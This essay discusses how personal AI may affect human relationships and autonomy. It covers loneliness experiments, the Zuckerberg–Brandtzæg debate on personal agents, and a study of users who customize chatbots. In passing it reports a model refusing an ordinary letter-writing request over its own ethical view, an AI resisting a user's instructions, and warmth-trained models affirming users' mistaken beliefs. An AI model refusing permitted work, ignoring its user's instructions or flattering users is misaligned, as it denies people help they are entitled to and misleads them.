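The experiment has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have reported becoming more sociable because they expected to. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. The mechanism is also less clear than the main result. In written comments, 42% of the abstainers reported little or no change in their social lives. Only 8% mentioned turning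 to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 9% credited free time or fewer distractions from using their devices less. Giving up another absorbing app might therefore have had some of the same effect.

AI companions relieved loneliness in an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, while giving up AI relieved it in one by Zhao and colleagues. Both results can be true because the experiments made different comparisons. The first compared an AI companion with what a person might do in the next few minutes, and the second compared two weeks of ordinary life with and without an assistant. In the Stanford HAI article, Yutong Zhang, who worked on the Stanford study, calls AI companionship a "social snack". Like a snack before dinner, it could relieve loneliness for a while and still reduce a person's appetite for human contact.

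### The missing evidence on acquaintances

None of these studies yet tests the most distinctive prediction of AI individualism, that weak ties will suffer most. Fang and colleagues used a scale of social engagement that includes both family and friends. The first Stanford survey measured close networks, and its successor measured time spent with people in person, regardless of relationship. Zhao and colleagues counted interactions without reporting whether the other person was a close relative or an acquaintance.

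This matters because total contact and weak ties can move in opposite directions. If the newcomer from the earlier example gave up her chatbot and called her sister every evening instead, she would have more contact with people and feel less lonely, but she would still know nobody in town. The abstainers' examples don't settle which kind of contact increased, since they mentioned both asking family members for recipes and brainstorming with colleagues. If most of the extra contact was with relatives and close friends, the experiment is good evidence for displacement but rather poor evidence for Brandtzæg's version of it.

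A study that could settle the matter would randomly assign access to AI and measure people's whole networks, including acquaintances, several times. It would have to run for much longer than two weeks, because that is too short to show whether someone has lost touch with an acquaintance they see twice a year. A year would be a reasonable minimum. Zhao and colleagues offered $40 a week for giving up AI, and at that rate a year would cost about $2,080 per person, or roughly $2 million for a thousand people. Researchers could reduce the cost by blocking only some uses, such as personal advice, or by giving free premium subscriptions to a random half of a group of light users.

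Acquaintances are harder to measure than friends because people forget them when asked to list the people they know. Sociologists avoid this problem by asking whether someone knows a nurse, an electrician or a lawyer, for example, well enough to ask them a question. Researchers could repeat such questions every few months and ask how close each contact is, when the two last spoke, and whether they have friends in common. They should also ask who has come to the participant for help, since the theory predicts a loss of reciprocity as well as information.

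If Brandtzæg and his colleagues are right, people with full access to AI would lose more acquaintances than people without it, or make fewer new ones, while their close relationships would change less. If AI supplements human contact, their networks would stay the same size or grow. If close relationships suffered most, that would support the worry that AI displaces human contact but contradict the theory's account of which relationships it displaces.

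Assigning individuals would still miss part of the effect. If the newcomer gives up AI but her neighbors keep theirs, she may seek their company while they have no reason to seek hers. Researchers could instead assign whole groups, such as the floors of a student residence at the start of the first year, when few people know one another. They could then check whether residents who seldom use AI make fewer acquaintances on floors where everyone else has it. If so, that would be direct evidence of the loss to a community that Brandtzæg describes.

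## Whether a personal AI makes people more independent

People might accept seeing less of one another if AI made them freer. The newcomer in the earlier example had only her husband's relatives to ask for a doctor's name, so she had to respect their customs to get it. She could ask a chatbot without having to do that. Brandtzæg grants that AI can make people more autonomous in this sense. But he objects that they come to depend on the companies that supply the AI instead of on other people, and may not notice because the AI appears to do what they want.

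### Zuckerberg's case for personal agents

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, takes the opposite view in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay the company published on August 10, 2026. He wants everyone to have a personal agent, an AI that understands the user's goals and works around the clock on their health, finances, career and relationships.

People disagree about how to live, and he argues that there is no objective answer. A single superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds human abilities) would therefore, in his view, have to favor some people's values over others'. He would rather give each person an AI that pursues that person's goals. He believes people's competing interests would then keep one another in check, as they do in markets and democracies.

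Zuckerberg argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he says, justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side often has more skill and money than the other.

He also redefines alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend. He thinks a personal agent should share its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, and that most AI companies instead use alignment to enforce their own values. He mentions a model that refused to help write a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical.

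Several of his commitments would limit Meta's power. He promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what users tell their agents. He also promises that Meta will again release some open-source models and that its independent directors will have a role in approving the safety criteria for new models. Free versions would reach billions of people, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction.

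Zuckerberg also does not expect agents to isolate people. His agent plans recipes that he and his daughter bake together at weekends. This is close to what Brandtzæg and his colleagues mean by hybrid social design, although it helps a strong tie rather than the weak ties they worry about most.

### Brandtzæg's reply

Brandtzæg replied two days later in his Tech Policy Press essay. He agrees that a single, centralized superintelligence would be dangerous, because it would make authoritarian control much easier. But he argues that billions of agents running in a few companies' data centers create only "an illusion of decentralization". The companies still decide which models exist, how they behave, what they cost and how far users can personalize them.

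Zuckerberg's lawyer example helps show where he and Brandtzæg differ. Suppose a tenant uses the free lawyer in court against a large property company, which wins the auction for a hundred times as much computing power. Brandtzæg objects that auctions allocate resources by purchasing power, not need. The tenant may still be much better off than someone who can't afford a lawyer today, so personal AI could help people even if Brandtzæg is right. It is harder to see how it would balance power between the two sides, since that depends on how good their lawyers are relative to each other.

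Zuckerberg's essay partly concedes that the balance depends on companies. He writes that to keep people in control of AI that can improve itself, Meta and other companies must build enough computing capacity and commit most of it to people's own goals. Users would have to trust the companies to keep that commitment. The new role for Meta's directors is a real check, but Meta's users don't elect the board, and Zuckerberg acknowledges that the company is founder-controlled.

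Brandtzæg also doubts that companies will put users first when it costs them money. He notes that days before Zuckerberg's essay appeared, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to address harms from its products. Meta had already received a $375 million penalty after a jury found that it had deceived people about the safety of its products and enabled others to sexually exploit young users. The case concerned social media, so it is weak evidence of how Meta's agents will behave, but it is a good reason to want outside oversight.

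PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, pointed out that the essay never mentions advertising, which brings in most of Meta's revenue. If advertisers also pay for free agents, Meta will have a reason to let the agents serve advertisers as well as users. Axios reported in *Zuckerberg* (2026) that Meta's existing policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its AI service, although it had recently added an incognito mode.

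Open models are a better answer to Brandtzæg's point about infrastructure. Meta's new open model, Muse Glimmer, can run on a personal computer, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026). A company can't withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded, so its users wouldn't face the kind of loss people complained of when OpenAI introduced GPT-5. But the company that trained the model still shaped how it describes the world. Chan and Ortutay (2026), of the Associated Press, reported a related criticism from Matt Lane of the campaign group Fight for the Future. Lane supports open-source AI but says only Meta gains if everyone uses systems Meta designed.

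Brandtzæg has another objection, which would apply even if everyone owned their AI outright. Problems such as climate change, pandemics and inequality require people to decide and act together, and he doesn't think giving each person a better assistant will make them do so.

A case Brandtzæg discusses in the 2025 University of Oslo news release can help test both positions. The municipality of Tromsø, in northern Norway, proposed closing eight schools on the basis of a report that cited sources AI had made up. If every parent in Tromsø had had a capable agent, some of the agents would probably have spotted the false sources, which is how Zuckerberg expects a balance of power to work. But each agent might then have argued for keeping its user's school open. The town would still have had to decide which schools to close, if any, and the parents who lost would have had to accept the result.

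### Model power and pseudo-autonomy

Zuckerberg's argument takes users' goals as given, so an agent succeeds if it helps people get what they want. Brandtzæg's work on "model power" raises the possibility that the AI also influences what they want and which options they consider.

The Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten developed the idea in the 1970s. A "model" here is someone's understanding of how some part of the world works. People have model power when others have no equivalent model of their own and so must accept theirs. In *Model Monopoly and Communication* (1973), Bråten criticized attempts to make organizations and societies more democratic merely by giving people more opportunities to communicate.

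Suppose a factory's managers invite workers to discuss which production line to close, and bring forecasts that rank the lines by cost per unit. To be taken seriously, the workers have to learn the managers' terms. Soon everyone is arguing about which line costs most per unit, and nobody asks whether that is the right measure. More meetings would make the workers better at using the managers' model without giving them one of their own. If no other model is available, the managers have a model monopoly. Bråten later described being dominated by another mind's model as ruling out rival perspectives, "including one's own".

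Brandtzæg, Skjuve and Følstad applied this to chatbots in *Understanding Model Power in Social AI* (2024), which reviews studies of users. They suggest that social AI may have a disproportionate influence on conversations and could lead to model monopolies, in which users' views of the world become more alike.

Suppose the newcomer asks her chatbot what kind of work would suit her. It suggests five occupations. She rules out three, asks about the other two and picks one. The chatbot followed her instructions and she made each of these decisions herself, but it chose the five occupations she considered. Brandtzæg calls this "a pseudo-autonomy through pseudo-dialogue". The user feels independent because the exchange feels like a conversation between equals.

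In his story about the school letter, Zuckerberg is also complaining about a company's values getting into its model. But a user can easily notice a refusal and go elsewhere, whereas the newcomer has no such warning because her chatbot was helpful.

Brandtzæg goes too far when he describes talking to AI as "one-way communication", since users can question an answer and get a different one. It would be more accurate to call the influence unequal. AI can also weaken other people's model power. A patient who discusses a diagnosis with a chatbot may be better able to question the doctor, and a tenant may understand a lease that previously only the landlord's lawyer understood.

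Zuckerberg's proposals fit Bråten's theory in one respect. In the theory, a model monopoly ends when people have a real alternative. Zuckerberg wants several leading companies to offer models with different values so that the models can check one another, though it is unclear how different those models would be.

Brandtzæg suspects they would be too similar. The main AI companies are American and train their models on vast amounts of American data, which he believes can affect the values, norms and decisions of people elsewhere. His team estimates that as little as 0.1% of what goes into models like ChatGPT is Norwegian, though he doesn't explain in the news release how they arrived at this figure. Norway has only about 0.07% of the world's population, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. His concern is stronger when applied to how much of the data is American. But training data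 alone doesn't determine which values a model expresses, because companies also adjust its behavior afterwards.

### What users gain by customizing an AI

If personal AI does give people control, those who have deliberately shaped one should have the most. Skjuve and colleagues studied such people between November 2025 and April 2026, recruiting them in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked 1,071 respondents whether they had personalized an AI in a lasting way, for example with custom instructions, and excluded the 858 who didn't give a clear yes. They also excluded 16 people who seemed to have misunderstood what customization meant and 28 who appeared to have used AI to answer the questions, which left 169 people.

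Only about one in five respondents said they had customized an AI, even though the researchers had recruited people with experience of social AI. Most of the final group had customized ChatGPT or another OpenAI service.

The participants answered open-ended questions, writing about 200 words on average, and the researchers sorted the answers into themes. Most people had several motives. Overall, 83% wanted more useful practical support, 40% wanted emotional support or companionship, 24% wanted an AI they could trust more, and 19% wanted more pushback. Smaller groups wanted to adjust how human the AI seemed, make it more playful, or turn it into an extension of themselves.

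Participants customized their AI mostly by trial and error, and about 70% revised it after first setting it up. While 41% involved the AI itself in the process, 55% worked alone. Some of those who worked alone wanted to keep the AI's opinions out of it, some thought a machine had no opinions to offer, and others had never thought of asking. One participant who did ask explained that "The AI know more about itself than I do". This is very close to Bråten's definition of model power, because the user relied on the AI's account for lack of a better one. Relying on it was also risky, because chatbots can be wrong about how they work.

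Seventy-nine percent reported better practical support, and 8% said the AI had given them somewhere to discuss difficult things. Although 40% had wanted emotional support or companionship, the 8% may understate how many got it, because the researchers counted closer relationships with the AI separately and people often leave things out when answering open questions.

One participant said that thanks to the AI they spent less time talking to their partner, family and friends about upsetting things, and saw this as sparing those people distress. In this case, the AI replaced some of the participant's contact with people close to them.

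Many participants also said they felt a stronger sense of autonomy and ownership, and some were proud of what they had made. Skjuve and colleagues suggest that part of this may be pseudo-autonomy, because users may not know which behavior comes from their own instructions and which the provider built in. A few participants noticed the limits of their control. One had told an AI to stop agreeing with everything and found it "quite resistant to my instructions". Another said that it was the same system "beneath whatever shell I created".

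Others may have trusted their AI more than they should have. Several thought that customizing it had made it more reliable, and one reported accuracy of over 90%, but the researchers didn't check whether the customized systems were more accurate. They also cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to affirm a user's mistaken beliefs. If custom instructions have the same effect, someone who asks for a friendlier AI could unknowingly get a less reliable one. They may not have that effect, though, because telling a model to be friendly changes it much less than retraining it does.

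The study therefore shows that people felt more in control, but it didn't measure how much control they had or whether they saw less of other people. The researchers also used the theory of AI individualism to design the questionnaire, though not to code the answers. One item asked what it meant "to have an AI that you can shape or make your own", so it's unsurprising that people wrote about ownership. Researchers could test control more directly by giving users their own AI and a standard version, unlabeled, and asking them which was which. They could also ask users which behaviors they had set themselves and compare the answers with the actual instructions.

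Nearly a fifth of the study's participants wanted an AI that would resist and disagree with them, which complicates the idea that people want agreeable company from AI. Brandtzæg values human relationships partly because other people do this. One of the few participants who made their AI colder did it "so I feel a bit more in control".

Yet the same participant described the AI as an extension of their own thinking, like "a conversation in my own head". People who hear the AI's suggestions as their own thoughts have less reason to question them, so making an AI less friendly may protect someone from growing attached to it but do little to reduce model power.

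### Public alternatives and regulation

Brandtzæg's proposals are mostly political. He ends his reply to Zuckerberg by asking which forms of AI should be public goods, and which decisions people should make through democratic deliberation rather than leave to "personal optimization". He wants AI to strengthen schools, public health systems and local communities, and institutions that can hold its makers accountable. In the University of Oslo news release, he also calls for regulation, arguing that AI is a commercial project run by a few American companies and billionaires.

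Brandtzæg doesn't set out a detailed program, and the proposals would solve different problems. A publicly owned Norwegian model could reduce dependence on American companies and might reflect Norwegian life better. But if everyone in Norway used it for everything, it would be a model monopoly too. Bråten's theory suggests that people need several models that really differ, and enough knowledge of their own to question them.

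Skjuve and colleagues make the more modest recommendation that companies tell users which parts of an AI's behavior they can change and which the provider has fixed, and give them feedback about the limits of customization. This would give users a more accurate idea of how much control they have without increasing it.

The Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises on policy, used Brandtzæg's term "AI individualism" to introduce its project "Artificial Intimacy". The project examines how close relationships with AI may affect individuals and society. The board sees possible benefits, such as less loneliness and better digital services, and risks of dependency, emotional manipulation and "hidden influence". The last of these is close to what Brandtzæg means by model power.

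The board planned an expert group to write a report and identify policy solutions, and a citizen panel to try the technology and discuss it. The panel is a small example of the public deliberation Brandtzæg wants. The board scheduled the work for autumn 2025, but its entry in a European database of technology assessments lists July 2026 as the end date. On the project page, the board promises a written report but makes no recommendations.
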